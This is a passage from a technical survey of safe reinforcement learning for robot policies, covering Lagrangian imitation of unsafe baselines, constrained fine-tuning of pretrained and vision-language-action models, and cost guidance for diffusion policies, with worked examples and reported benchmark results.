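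A small example shows how λ settles at a value. Suppose the safe policy can change only how far it shifts the push sideways, x centimetres, so the imitation term is x². If the average predicted safety is 7.4 without a shift and rises by 0.2 per centimetre, the arm has to shift the push by 2 cm to reach 7.80.

For a given λ, the loss is lowest at x = 0.1λ. At the start, λ and the shift are both zero, and the shortfall is 0.4. With a step size of 10, λ rises to 4, then 7.2, then 9.8, and eventually settles at 20, where the shift is 2 cm. With a step size of 100, λ jumps from 0 to 40. The shift becomes 4 cm, the predicted safety exceeds the threshold by 0.4, and λ drops back to zero. The arm then alternates forever between the original push and a detour twice as wide as necessary.

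In this example the policy adapts fully to each new λ, but in the real loop it takes only one small step per change. It therefore lags behind, and oscillation can start at lower step sizes, so Zhang and colleagues require the policy's step size to be much larger than the multiplier's. *SafeRL-Kit* sets the multiplier's learning rate to a thirtieth of the policy's in its own Lagrangian algorithm, which also starts λ at zero.

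Going straight to the best λ at every pass would be worse. For a fixed policy, the loss is linear in λ, so the best value is zero if the policy meets the threshold and the largest permitted value if it doesn't. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches for a new λ at each round, but it adds a term that grows with the square of λ.

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) explains why such algorithms oscillate near the limit. Once a policy becomes safe, its multiplier falls, so the reward regains influence and pulls the policy back across the limit. In the dual-agent method, imitation replaces the reward, so the pull is towards a policy known to be unsafe.

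### The arm experiment

The cube task tests the method on a truly pre-trained policy. The robot is a simulated Franka Panda, a common research arm. Zhang and colleagues trained the baseline with hindsight experience replay, which let it learn from failed pushes too, and then froze it. The safe policy's safe success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task without any violation, reached about 80%.

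For comparison, they also used the pre-trained policy in different ways with two earlier methods. Adding the safety layer on top of the policy reached about 50%. They also trained new networks to imitate the baseline, then trained one further with a safety layer and another with constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. Both of these networks stayed below 30%.

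The poor results from cloned starts suggest that having the skill at the beginning of safety training is not enough. The dual-agent method uses the baseline throughout training, and its imitation term pulls the safe policy back whenever it drifts from a useful movement. This signal is available in every state, while the task's reward stays at −1 until the cube reaches its spot. CPO has to learn from that sparse reward, and it uses only fresh experience. The complete method does better in these comparisons, but they don't show how much of its advantage comes from continued imitation and how much from reusing old experience.

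About a fifth of the episodes still ended without a safe success. That rate would be far too high for a warehouse arm that pushes thousands of objects a day, although the severity depends on whether the arm collided or only failed to deliver the cube. The results come from three training runs with different random seeds, all in simulation.

A frozen policy of the same kind can also be made safer without training a second policy to imitate it. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) froze a Panda policy that had also learned with hindsight experience replay and added a guardrail that corrects its actions at run time. Over 100 simulated episodes, the collision rate fell from 70% to zero while the arm reached its goal every time. The two methods can't be ranked from these figures, because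 the arm only had to move its hand to a point past an obstacle, which is easier than pushing an object around one. Still, a full imitation stage may be unnecessary on an easy enough task.

### The four-legged robot

For the simulated four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues trained both policies from scratch at the same time rather than correcting a pre-trained one. The baseline learned to run without regard to the speed limit or the lane, and the safe policy imitated the baseline while the baseline was still improving.

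The safe policy reached its return of 898 after 500,000 steps of experience. The three competing algorithms were CPO, PPO-L and TRPO-L, the last two of which add a Lagrange multiplier to standard reinforcement learning. They reached returns of 915 to 944 after 10 million steps, twenty times as many.

Part of this saving may come from reusing data rather than from the second policy. All three competitors are on-policy, so they discard their experience after each update, whereas the dual-agent method keeps its experience in a replay buffer and reuses it. In *SafeRL-Kit*, the same group attributes the tens of millions of steps that an older software package needed to that package's on-policy algorithms. Comparing the dual-agent method with an off-policy algorithm that trains a single policy on the same buffer would show what the second policy contributes.

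Zhang and colleagues claim only a near-optimal result. The slightly lower return would be acceptable in many applications, but on this task a good safe policy is probably close to a good unsafe one, since the robot can run in much the same way at a lower speed.

The evidence for the method comes from two simulated tasks, and no independent repetition of either experiment seems to have been published. Only one of the tasks starts from an existing policy, and neither involves camera images or a baseline as large as the VLA models now in use. The loop does not rule out a large baseline, since one could compute the frozen baseline's action once for each stored state and keep it in the buffer. But the new network would have to learn all the baseline's skills by imitation, which is much harder than learning one push from 21 numbers.

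### Unsafe actions during training, and later alternatives

With a frozen baseline, half of the practice moves come from a policy that is unsafe and never improves. Lowering its share would reduce collisions, but it would also give the critics fewer examples of danger and the safe policy fewer visits to the useful states. For a real robot, the engineer would probably want to start in simulation or from existing recordings.

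Li, Kooij and Spaan address this problem for off-policy algorithms that train one policy. These algorithms usually explore actions that look likely to increase reward, without limiting the cost. Where predicted cost is below the limit, their method also follows the reward, but it shortens any exploratory step that would take the cost over the limit. Where the cost is already too high, it explores only in directions that should improve both reward and cost. They tested it in simulation on running, navigation and driving tasks, and report controlled costs during training and good final policies. They caution that it can't control the cost while the critics are still unreliable, especially early in training. The dual-agent method also has the least information about what is dangerous at that stage.

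A safe teacher can prevent some of the early harm, but an engineer who has only an unsafe policy doesn't have one. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a teacher that learned lane changes on one simulated motorway steps in when a student on another is about to do something unsafe, and it steps in less as the student improves. The roles are reversed in the dual-agent method, where the teacher supplies the skill and the student has to learn safety.

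*RECREG* (2026) also trains a task policy and a backup policy at the same time, but it deploys both. The task policy acts as long as the robot is in a state from which the backup is likely to keep it safe, and otherwise the backup takes over. A task policy whose unsafe actions are always replaced may keep proposing them, so its training has to account for the replacement. The dual-agent method avoids this problem by training the corrections into a single network, but it has no separate check at run time that could catch an error in that network.

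The method of Liu and colleagues trains more like the dual-agent method. When the critic predicts that the policy's current action will lead to a violation, the algorithm samples small random changes to that action and picks one that lowers the predicted violation while staying close to the original. Training then pulls the policy towards the chosen action, unless none of the samples is an improvement. In simulated benchmark tasks, this reduced violations and oscillations while the return stayed similar or improved. The method needs no baseline policy to imitate, but unlike the dual-agent method, it needs the task's reward.

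## Fine-tuning the original policy's weights under a safety limit

The dual-agent method has to copy all of the baseline's skills into a new network. An engineer who has the baseline's weights can instead continue training them under a safety limit. The policy then starts with those skills, and the difficulty is keeping them as the weights change.

### Constrained training from the old weights

The simplest version takes an ordinary algorithm for the constrained problem and replaces its random starting weights with the old ones. Unlike the dual-agent method, it needs the task's reward. A Lagrangian algorithm looks for

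$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_R(\pi_\theta)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi_\theta)-d\big),$$

where θ stands for the policy's weights. It alternates between changing the weights to increase this expression and adjusting λ, much as the dual-agent method does. In the cube task, suppose the straight push takes 12 steps, three of them in collision, while the detour takes 15 steps and touches nothing. Leaving out the term λd, which is the same for both, the straight push scores −12 − 3λ and the detour −15. Training therefore favours the detour once λ exceeds 1.

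CPO, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, chooses each update to maximise predicted reward while keeping predicted cost below the limit and the KL divergence from the current policy below a small bound. The predictions are linear approximations, so they hold only for small changes. If the starting policy's cost is far above the limit, there may be no small change that brings it below, and the first updates have to go towards reducing cost. The KL bound applies to each update separately, so after hundreds of updates the policy can be far from where it started, and CPO has no term to preserve its original skill.

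### Why a warm start can fail

Engineers call training from old weights a warm start. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, tested it on simulated robots that run or circle under a cost limit of 20. Their starting policies came from offline safe reinforcement learning, which learns only from recordings. They then continued training with a standard Lagrangian algorithm, running three new episodes per update. The table gives return and cost for three of the tasks, with their own method, Marvel, in the last column.

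| Task | Starting policy | Warm start, 100 updates | Warm start, 500 updates | Marvel, 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11.0 | 55 / 0.0 | 177 / 18.5 | 580 / 19.2 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14.0 | 73 / 71.1 | 142 / 24.1 | 331 / 18.8 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72.0 | 384 / 64.4 | 391 / 16.9 | 538 / 17.0 |

In BallCircle the warm-started policy became so cautious that it lost two thirds of its return. In CarCircle it lost even more of its return and became unsafe.

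Chen and colleagues blame the critics and Lagrange multiplier carried over from offline training. Offline training can't test unfamiliar actions, so it is designed to assign a high cost to actions missing from the recordings. Most recorded steps are safe, so the critic also learns to assign almost no cost to familiar actions. When new trials begin, it therefore rates the policy's existing behavior as safe and anything new as dangerous. If the recordings only showed an arm passing an obstacle on the left, the critic would rate a shorter route on the right as risky even when it was clear, and the policy would have little reason to try it.

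They measured this error by comparing the critics' ranking of actions with the results of running the policy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For recorded actions, the reward critic's correlation was −0.39 in BallCircle and −0.51 in CarRun, so it tended to rank worse actions above better ones.

The right multiplier depends on the algorithm as well as the task. In BallCircle, one offline algorithm settled on about 1,500, while the online algorithm needed about 0.65. Reusing the offline value for online fine-tuning would therefore stop the policy from exploring.

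Marvel corrects the critics before any new trials. It freezes the policy and retrains the critics on the old recordings with the ordinary update, without the penalty for unfamiliar actions. It also adds a small bonus where the policy is uncertain, which encourages exploration later. The reward critic's rank correlation rose to 0.83 in both tasks, and the cost critic's rose to 0.83 in BallCircle and 0.49 in CarRun. The gains were smaller for randomly chosen actions, which the reward critic still ranked no better than chance in CarRun.

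Once trials resume, Marvel sets the multiplier with a controller that adds the present excess over the limit, the accumulated excess, and any recent rise in cost, so the multiplier can react immediately to a jump in cost. The controller also adjusts its strength in proportion to (cost − limit)/cost. With a limit of 20, this ratio is 0.72 at a cost of 72, zero at 20 and −1 at 10, so the controller acts strongly when violations are large and weakens below the limit.

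CarRun is the most relevant row of the table because its starting policy's cost was far above the limit. Marvel reduced the cost from 72 to 17 and kept 99% of the return, while the warm start had lost 28% of the return by the end. In AntCircle, which also had an unsafe starting policy, Marvel reduced the cost from 39 to zero without lowering the return. The warm-started policies in these comparisons used the same controller as Marvel, so the differences come from the critics. The old critics were still worth keeping, because when Chen and colleagues retrained newly initialised critics in the same way in BallCircle, the policy ended with a return of 1.2 and a cost of 51.

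A policy trained only for its task has no cost critic to correct, so the engineer would first have to train one on recordings of the frozen policy that include violations. Cost can also jump when fine-tuning begins, which does no harm in Chen and colleagues' simulations but may on a real robot.

In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) also find that direct fine-tuning usually makes a policy both less capable and less safe. They keep the old policy, add a new one, and choose at random between the two policies' proposed actions, favouring the action with the higher predicted value. This arrangement isn't safe by itself. Chen and colleagues tested the reward-only method that *FOSP* extends, and it finished above the cost limit in four of six tasks. Cao and colleagues add safety constraints and report nearly zero cost in simulation.

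### SPACE: a distance limit that widens

A warm start has another weakness. Yang and colleagues point out that a policy initialised from a very confident baseline may never explore. Their algorithm, SPACE, therefore trains a new network and uses the baseline as a reference, so it also works when the baseline's weights aren't available. Each update has three steps:

1. Change the policy to increase reward, within a small KL divergence of the current policy.
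2. If the result is too far from the baseline, make the smallest change that brings it within the permitted distance.
3. If the predicted cost is above the limit, make the smallest change that brings it below.

The last two steps are projections, so they leave a policy unchanged if it already meets the condition. Because the cost projection comes last, it takes priority over the baseline. The baseline still influences every update, whereas a warm start uses it only once.

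If the permitted distance from the baseline is fixed, steps 2 and 3 can undo each other. Suppose the arm has to shift its push sideways by at least 2 cm to be safe, the baseline doesn't shift it at all, and the permitted distance is 1.5 cm. No policy meets both conditions, so step 2 pulls the shift back to 1.5 cm, step 3 pushes it out to 2 cm, and the next update repeats this. This can't happen with a safe baseline, because the baseline itself meets both conditions. If the baseline is unsafe, the designer would have to know in advance how far away the nearest safe policy is to set a large enough distance.

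SPACE starts with a small distance and widens it whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous update. The new distance is

$$h_D \leftarrow h_D+v\,\big(J_C-d\big)^2,$$

where v is a constant. With v = 0.1 and a cost limit of 2.5, a cost of 4.5 widens the distance by 0.4 and a cost of 3.0 by only 0.025. A cost of 0.5 also widens it by 0.4, because the square ignores the sign. This is useful when an overcautious baseline is holding back the reward. The permitted distance never shrinks, so the baseline guides the policy most at the beginning.

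Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough increase makes the two regions overlap, but not that the overlap contains the best policy. They suggest rerunning the algorithm with the learned policy as the new baseline.

They tested SPACE on five simulated tasks:

- collecting green apples while limiting the number of red ones
- moving in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area
- controlling traffic lights, with no light red for more than seven seconds
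- guiding autonomous cars through a merge without slowing human drivers for more than ten seconds
- racing a car with at most five uses of the brakes

SPACE reportedly earned 40% more reward and had 10 times fewer violations on average than the algorithms tested against it. These included versions of CPO with an added imitation term, whose weight was either fixed or reduced over time. Only SPACE met the cost limit in every task. In the traffic-light task, it earned less reward than some competitors, but those did not meet the limit.

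Two further tests are more relevant to unsafe baselines. In the circle task, using the widening distance led to 2.3 times as much reward as using a fixed one. In the apple and circle tasks, SPACE met the limit whether its baseline was overcautious or unsafe. Learning was faster early on with the unsafe baseline, which earned more reward, and faster later with the cautious one. These results support the widening rule, but none of the tasks involves a robot arm, and the two traffic limits concern fairness more than physical harm.

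### Protecting the weights that matter

SPACE measures distance between actions. One can also limit changes to the weights themselves, as in Safe Continual Domain Adaptation, which Josifovski and colleagues proposed in 2025 for policies that keep learning after they move from simulation to a real robot. It combines safe reinforcement learning with a penalty on changing parameters that mattered before. The usual form of such a penalty is

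$$\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2,$$

where θᵢ is a weight, Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old behaviour depends on it, and μ sets the overall strength. Suppose one weight has an importance of 10 and another of 0.1. Changing the first by 0.2 adds 0.2μ to the loss, and changing the second by the same amount adds only 0.002μ. Training will therefore make a correction through the second weight if it can, which reduces catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during further training.

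If the original policy is unsafe, the penalty may preserve its unsafe behavior along with its skill. Some of the weights that produce the straight path through the red cube may also be the ones that let the arm move at all. Less forgetting therefore doesn't by itself make a policy safe. The penalty is better suited to adapting an already acceptable policy to new conditions than to correcting one whose habitual movement is the problem.

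### Fine-tuning vision-language-action models

Fine-tuning is most attractive for VLA models, because their training is so expensive to repeat. As Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe, developers first train the vision and language parts on internet data and then train the model to imitate robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, a widely used example, has 7 billion parameters. Imitation requires neither a reward nor a cost, so a safety method has to supply both before it can start. (Models that produce actions by diffusion or flow need different updates, such as those in PACT.)

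SafeVLA, which Borong Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, is the usual point of comparison. It fine-tunes a VLA model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and a Lagrange multiplier on the expected cost. In its benchmark, Safety-CHORES, a simulated mobile robot must find places or fetch objects in furnished homes while avoiding hazards such as fragile items and blind corners.

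*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) compared SafeVLA with fine-tuning that ignores safety. On the navigation tasks, SafeVLA raised the safe success rate from 45% to 59% and reduced the cost per episode from 13.2 to 1.8. Fetching was harder, with safe success rising from 15% to 34% and the cost falling only from 14.1 to 9.0.

#### SafeDojo: practising in a learned video model

SafeVLA has to collide during training to learn the penalty for a collision. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves this training into a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would show after a sequence of actions. For each group of tasks, it trains the video model on 1,500 simulated attempts, half with collisions and half without. The VLA model then practises only on predicted video.

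In each round, the VLA model produces 16 attempts from one camera image and instruction. The video model predicts the frames of each attempt, eight steps at a time. One network judges from these frames whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief collision still counts in a long attempt.

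Training then compares each attempt with the other 15. It measures how far the reward and the cost lie above the group's averages, in standard deviations, and combines them as

$$A=A_{\text{reward}}-\eta\,A_{\text{cost}},$$

where η is the Lagrange multiplier. Attempts with a positive A become more likely. An attempt that is one standard deviation above average in reward and two in cost scores 0.6 when η is 0.2, so training reinforces it despite the collision risk. When η is 0.6 it scores −0.2, and training suppresses it.

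The starting value of η strongly affects the results, as it does for a warm start. On one task, starting at 0.2 gave 58% safe success, while 0.1 gave 38% and 0.6 gave 26%. Training lasts at most 100 updates, which leaves little time to recover from a poor starting value.

The simulated tests used an arm moving household objects around an obstacle. The starting model had already learned from collision-free demonstrations, so its training took some account of safety. Its safe success rate was 39%, which SafeVLA raised to 45% and SafeDojo to 53%. Averaged across tasks, collisions occurred in 36% of episodes with the starting model, 29% with SafeVLA and 27% with SafeDojo, so most of SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA came from completing more tasks. With obstacle positions absent from training, the two methods tied on safe success at just under 50%, and SafeVLA collided slightly less often.

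SafeDojo's predicted cost averaged 0.10, well within its limit of 0.20, but real contacts were still common. The limit applies to the average of predicted contact probabilities, not to actual collisions. SafeDojo's developers say that meeting the limit doesn't establish that the deployed policy meets the original constraint.

They also tested the methods on real Franka arms in five tasks, with ten trials per task and a box in the way. They collected only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task on these robots, and no unsafe data.

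| Method | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 10% |
| PPO, reward only | 36% | 14% |
| WoVR, video model, reward only | 66% | 22% |
| SafeVLA | 40% | 36% |
| SafeDojo | 76% | 70% |

WoVR used a video model to improve the skill without a cost signal. The robot completed many more tasks, but it touched the box in two thirds of its successful runs. SafeVLA completed far fewer tasks, and nearly all of its successes were safe. Fifty trials per method are too few for precise rates, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between SafeDojo's 35 safe successes and SafeVLA's 18.

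#### ShieldVLA: separate training for safe and dangerous states

ShieldVLA trains for either reward or safety in each state, rather than trading reward against cost everywhere. Its safety critic estimates the worst future safety margin, known as a reachability value. If the policy's intended action scores above a small threshold, training uses only the reward. If it scores below, training drops the reward and changes the action in the direction the critic rates as safer. In the cube task, the policy would learn the fastest push in states where the arm can continue safely, and only how to escape in states where it can't.

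The critic needs a safety margin for every camera image, which Tayal and Nambi get from a vision-language model. In the obstacle-avoidance tasks, this model rates how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is moving towards it, whether they are touching, how much of the obstacle is hidden and how much room there is to manoeuvre. They combine these ratings in a weighted sum to get a danger score, which they calibrate with one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened. The vision-language model is only needed during training, and the finished policy runs without a filter.

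They tested ShieldVLA in five simulated environments and on no physical robot. The table gives the safe success rate and the cost per episode.

| Environment | No safety method | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car, seen from above | 8% / 45.7 | 22% / 2.7 | 32% / 1.3 |
| TurtleBot navigation | 30% / 22.2 | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.9 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 45% / 13.2 | 59% / 1.8 | 68% / 1.4 |
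| Safety-CHORES fetching | 15% / 14.1 | 34% / 9.0 | 49% / 5.5 |
| Franka arm reaching | 10% / 45.0 | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.5 |

Tayal and Nambi report an average success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's and an average cost 57% lower. The table supports the first figure, but its five cost reductions average about 47%, or 55% if one adds up the costs first. Success rate is higher and cost is lower in every environment, by margins that are large compared with the variation between three training runs. Still, in three of the five environments, fewer than half of the episodes ended in a safe success.

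ShieldVLA also coped better with changes in colour and lighting. When both changed, its cost on the TurtleBot rose from 6.9 to 10.7, while SafeVLA's rose from 14.6 to 22.7. In Safety-CHORES navigation, ShieldVLA's cost fell. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the critic gives more cautious estimates for unfamiliar images. The critic doesn't run alongside the finished policy, so the policy would have to have learned this caution during training.

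### Soft penalties or feasibility

ShieldVLA and FOSP are among the methods that divide states by feasibility, meaning whether a safe continuation exists. Both papers object to Lagrangian fine-tuning because it limits only the average cost and applies the same penalty weight in every state. A multiplier high enough for the dangerous states also magnifies the critic's small errors elsewhere, which can make the robot overly cautious. Cao and colleagues add that a soft penalty always leaves some chance of violation, and that the problem is worse with recorded data because costs are hard to estimate from it.

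FOSP states the alternative as two problems. Where the predicted future cost is zero, the policy maximises reward while keeping that cost at zero. Elsewhere, it minimises the future cost. Both problems also limit the policy's KL divergence from the recorded behaviour, so FOSP still has to balance safety against closeness to that behaviour.

Cao and colleagues call the zero-cost condition a hard constraint, but its reliability depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic wrongly rates a state as safe, the policy receives no safety signal there, whereas a Lagrangian penalty might still discourage unsafe actions. Small risks can also go uncorrected. ShieldVLA's critic averages over the possible next states, so its estimate may stay above the threshold despite a 1% chance of a collision. Twenty such moves would give an 18% chance of at least one collision. Tayal and Nambi report measured safety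 and claim no guarantee, because the critic learns from limited data and imperfect labels.

The two approaches also overlap. ShieldVLA multiplies its safety term by a weight that, like a Lagrange multiplier, rises when the average cost exceeds a budget. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight has no effect in states that the critic classifies as safe.

In a direct comparison of the two ways of training on the simulated TurtleBot, Tayal and Nambi kept ShieldVLA's critic and labels but used them for a Lagrangian penalty in every state. This version had a cost of 7.8 and a safe success rate of 33%, compared with 6.9 and 54% for the full method and 14.6 and 34% for SafeVLA. The better critic and labels seem to account for most of the reduction in cost, and the separation of states for most of the gain in success. This agrees with the argument that a penalty in every state makes a robot too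 cautious, but the evidence is from one simulated robot.

The separation also depends on detailed labels. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the graded danger scores with a binary collision signal, safe success on the TurtleBot fell from 54% to 31% because training switched to escape too early. The cost also fell, from 6.9 to 2.8. With labels from only a contact sensor, the method still produced a much safer policy than SafeVLA, but that policy completed about as few tasks as SafeVLA did.

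## Making diffusion and flow policies respect constraints

Diffusion and flow policies refine random noise into an action or, more often, a short sequence of future actions called a chunk. To train a diffusion policy, engineers mix each demonstrated action with noise, and a network learns to predict the noise from the mixture and the robot's observation. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A flow policy's network instead predicts a velocity that moves the noisy action towards a clean one. Diffusion Policy, a widely used design, takes 100 steps per chunk, while π0.5, a VLA model, takes five.

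PPO and other policy-gradient algorithms are awkward to use on diffusion and flow policies. They make an action more or less probable according to its outcome, which requires its probability under both the old and new networks. A policy that outputs a Gaussian distribution gives this probability directly. A diffusion network only describes the small refinements that turn noise into an action, so the action's probability must be either estimated or computed by tracing the whole generation process back to the noise.

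### PACT: fine-tuning towards a safer direction

PACT, which Wu and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids computing probabilities. It starts from the reweighting formula, which multiplies the baseline's probability of each action by exp(−λ × cost). Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to the action gives

$$\nabla_a\log\pi^*(a)=\nabla_a\log\pi_B(a)-\lambda\,\nabla_a c(a).$$

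The normalising constant Z drops out because it is the same for every action. The first term on the right is the score, the direction in which the baseline's actions become more probable. A diffusion network already provides the score, because its noise prediction equals the score up to a scale factor. The second term points towards lower cost. Their sum is the denoising direction of the ideal safe policy, and Wu and colleagues use this direction as a teacher.

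Suppose the baseline's gripper positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the cost falls by 1 for each centimetre further to the left. With λ = 2, the teacher's bell curve lies 2 cm further left. If the baseline's standard deviation is 1 mm instead, the same cost and λ shift the curve by only 0.2 mm.

The teacher could control the robot directly, but it would have to compute the costs at every moment, and the costs depend on where the objects are. PACT therefore distils the teacher into the policy, so that the finished network needs only its usual observations. Training repeats five steps:

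1. Run the current policy and record its observations and actions.
2. Add noise to a recorded action and use the network to estimate the clean action.
3. Compute the cost gradient at that estimate and add it to the denoising direction of the previous round's policy.
4. Train the network to match the combined direction.
5. Make the result the new reference policy, and start the next round with a tighter constraint.

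In simulation, Wu and colleagues ran 20 rounds of 288 attempts each. They retrained all the weights of the smaller policies but trained only small added matrices in the larger ones.

PACT's printed algorithm subtracts the cost gradient from the network's noise prediction. Denoising then subtracts that prediction, so the correction would push the action towards higher cost. The results suggest that only the notation is wrong, but anyone implementing PACT should derive the sign again.

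#### Why the gradient enters late

The costs are defined for clean actions, but the teacher has to correct noisy ones. The exact correction would average over every clean action that a noisy action could still become, which takes too much computation, so PACT takes the cost gradient at a single estimated clean action. Early in denoising, this estimate blends many possible actions, but near the end it is almost exact. PACT therefore applies the gradient only when the noise level, which falls from 1 to 0, is below 0.03, or roughly the last three steps of a 100-step policy. When Wu and colleagues raised the cut-off to 0.1 or more, both safety and success often fell.

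#### Why the constraint tightens in stages

In theory, the stages do not change the result, because multiplying the probabilities by exp(−λ × cost / 20) twenty times is the same as multiplying them by exp(−λ × cost) once. But the policy collects its own training data, so under the full penalty its early deviations compound. In unfamiliar states, the teacher's direction combines poor guidance on the task with a strong push away from cost, and the next round of data comes from even less familiar states. Without the stages, success eventually fell to nearly zero on both tasks for which Wu and colleagues show the curves. Multiplying λ by 5 or 10 caused the same collapse on most tasks, even with stages.

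Adding information about the task doesn't necessarily prevent this deterioration. Wu and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate only attempts that were both successful and safe, and it deteriorated too. They suggest that each round concentrated on a small, unrepresentative set of attempts, which narrowed the policy's behaviour until it lost useful skills.

Each round also provably lowers the expected cost and keeps the policy's KL divergence from the previous round's policy at most proportional to how much the constraint tightened. The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and it compares the policies' actions only in states that the old policy visits. It therefore doesn't rule out the drift into new states that causes the collapse, although smaller steps make that drift less likely.

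#### What PACT penalises and what it achieved

Wu and colleagues use three costs. The first is the squared distance between the object and the line along which the gripper approaches, which makes the fingers less likely to poke the object. The second penalises objects that are out of line with each other, such as a bottle that isn't above the cup. The third penalises a gripper turned the wrong way. All three vary smoothly and are positive well before contact, so PACT doesn't need a safety critic. However, the designer has to know in advance which geometry leads to accidents. The bottle cost also overlaps with the test for successful pouring, so it gives PACT some information about the task.

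The tests measure safety separately from these costs. An attempt counts as safe if the gripper never pokes an object, no object falls freely more than 5 cm, and no object tips more than 60 degrees while the gripper isn't holding it. The table gives averages over seven two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, with varied lighting, textures and clutter. DP3 is a version of Diffusion Policy that takes 3D point clouds as input, and RDT-1B is a large general-purpose policy.

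| Policy | Success before | Success after | Safe before | Safe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
| DP3 | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| π0.5 | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

Both rates rose for every policy. The paper's headline figures, 31.0% fewer violations and 30.7% more success, don't follow simply from these averages. DP3 improved the least, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it often lacked the basic skill, which PACT can't supply.

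Even so, more than a third of each policy's attempts remained unsafe. Stacking blocks was particularly unsafe. After PACT, π0.5 stacked the blocks in 92% of attempts, but only 30% of attempts were safe, so at least 62% were both successful and unsafe.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same Diffusion Policy with PACT and with other methods, giving each the same amount of practice. Averaged over four tasks, 36% of attempts were safe before fine-tuning, 42% after PPO and 71% after PACT. PPO might have caught up with more practice, since it learns from a noisier signal. They also tried a simpler method, training the policy to imitate 1,000 recorded attempts by the teacher. This made 63% of attempts safe, and on stacking blocks it did better than PACT, with 59% against 48%.

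They also tested PACT on a real two-armed robot, with 25 trials for each of four tasks: moving an egg, pressing a nail into putty, tilting a capped bottle over a cup, and placing a heat sink on a graphics card. They report average gains of 36.0% in the safe rate and 36.8% in task progress, apparently in percentage points. Task progress includes partial credit for stages such as grasping and lifting. The largest gain was on the heat sink, which must be aligned to within millimetres.

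#### What PACT needs

PACT needs the policy's weights, differentiable cost functions and, during training, the positions of the objects. A simulator provides these positions. For the real robot, Wu and colleagues added a depth camera and several vision models, and used GPT-4o to decide which cost functions applied at each stage of a task. PACT still helped in simulation when the positions were off by about 2 cm. The finished policy needs none of this equipment and runs as fast as the original.

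The real robot also had to practise for eight rounds of 40 attempts per task, starting with the unsafe policy. Because PACT fixes λ in advance, training does not check whether the policy has reached a particular safety limit. Wu and colleagues recommend treating PACT as a way to reduce risk, not as a formal guarantee.

### Gradient guidance during denoising

Gradient guidance, the most common way to steer diffusion and flow policies, adds the cost gradient to the policy's denoising steps as the robot runs, without further training. It works with constraints unknown during training, such as a glass left beside a drawer, but it needs the positions of the objects at run time.

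Bhattacharya and colleagues explain why guidance often fails. Like PACT, it uses the gradient at the average clean action in place of the average gradient over all the clean actions that are still possible. The cost of the average action differs from the average cost by about

$$\tfrac12\,\big\langle \nabla^2 c,\ \mathrm{Cov}\big\rangle,$$

which grows with the curvature of the cost, ∇²c, and with the spread of the possible actions, Cov. The error in the gradient grows in the same way. As in the tree example, averaging a route to the left of the glass with one to the right gives a path straight through it, and the gradient there may lead towards neither route. A steeper cost comes closer to a strict ban on contact, but it also has more curvature and so makes the error worse. PACT limits the problem by using the gradient only at the end of denoising, when the spread is small.

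The average can be just as misleading for an arm's joints. In one example, two different arm postures put the hand in almost exactly the same place, but averaging their joint angles puts the hand 31 cm away. When Bhattacharya and colleagues tested guidance on reaching a target with the arm's hand pointing down, it succeeded in at most 6.7% of runs.

In a flat navigation task, the robot with guidance reached the goal safely in at least 98% of runs in three scenes where one safe corridor dominated. In two scenes where the only safe route was a narrow passage that the policy rarely used, it did so in 7% and 15% of runs. On the shelf task, the arm with guidance almost never collided but usually missed the cube, so only 32% of runs were safe and successful.

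More elaborate forms of guidance also gave mixed results. Trust Sampling, which takes several small correction steps and stops when the estimate becomes unreliable, reached 53% on the shelf task but needed more than four times as much computation. SafeDiffuser, which solves a small optimisation problem at each denoising step to keep the sample out of the unsafe region, was perfect on the navigation task but reached 13% on the shelf task. These comparisons come from a paper on a competing method, though the main settings of each method were tuned.

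### CS-Pi: redrawing near a safe action

CS-Pi, the method that Bhattacharya and colleagues propose, also leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It uses the constraint only on finished actions, so it never has to judge a noisy one. It generates an action and moves it to the nearest safe action, a correction called projection. Executing the projected action might waste the policy's skill, so CS-Pi uses it as a starting point for another draw. It mixes some noise back in and runs the policy's last denoising steps again:

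$$a_n=n\,a_{\text{safe}}+(1-n)\,\varepsilon,\qquad n=\frac{k}{k+\delta}.$$

Here a_safe is the projected action, ε is random noise, δ is how far the projection moved the action, and k is a setting. CS-Pi repeats this until the policy produces an action that is already safe.

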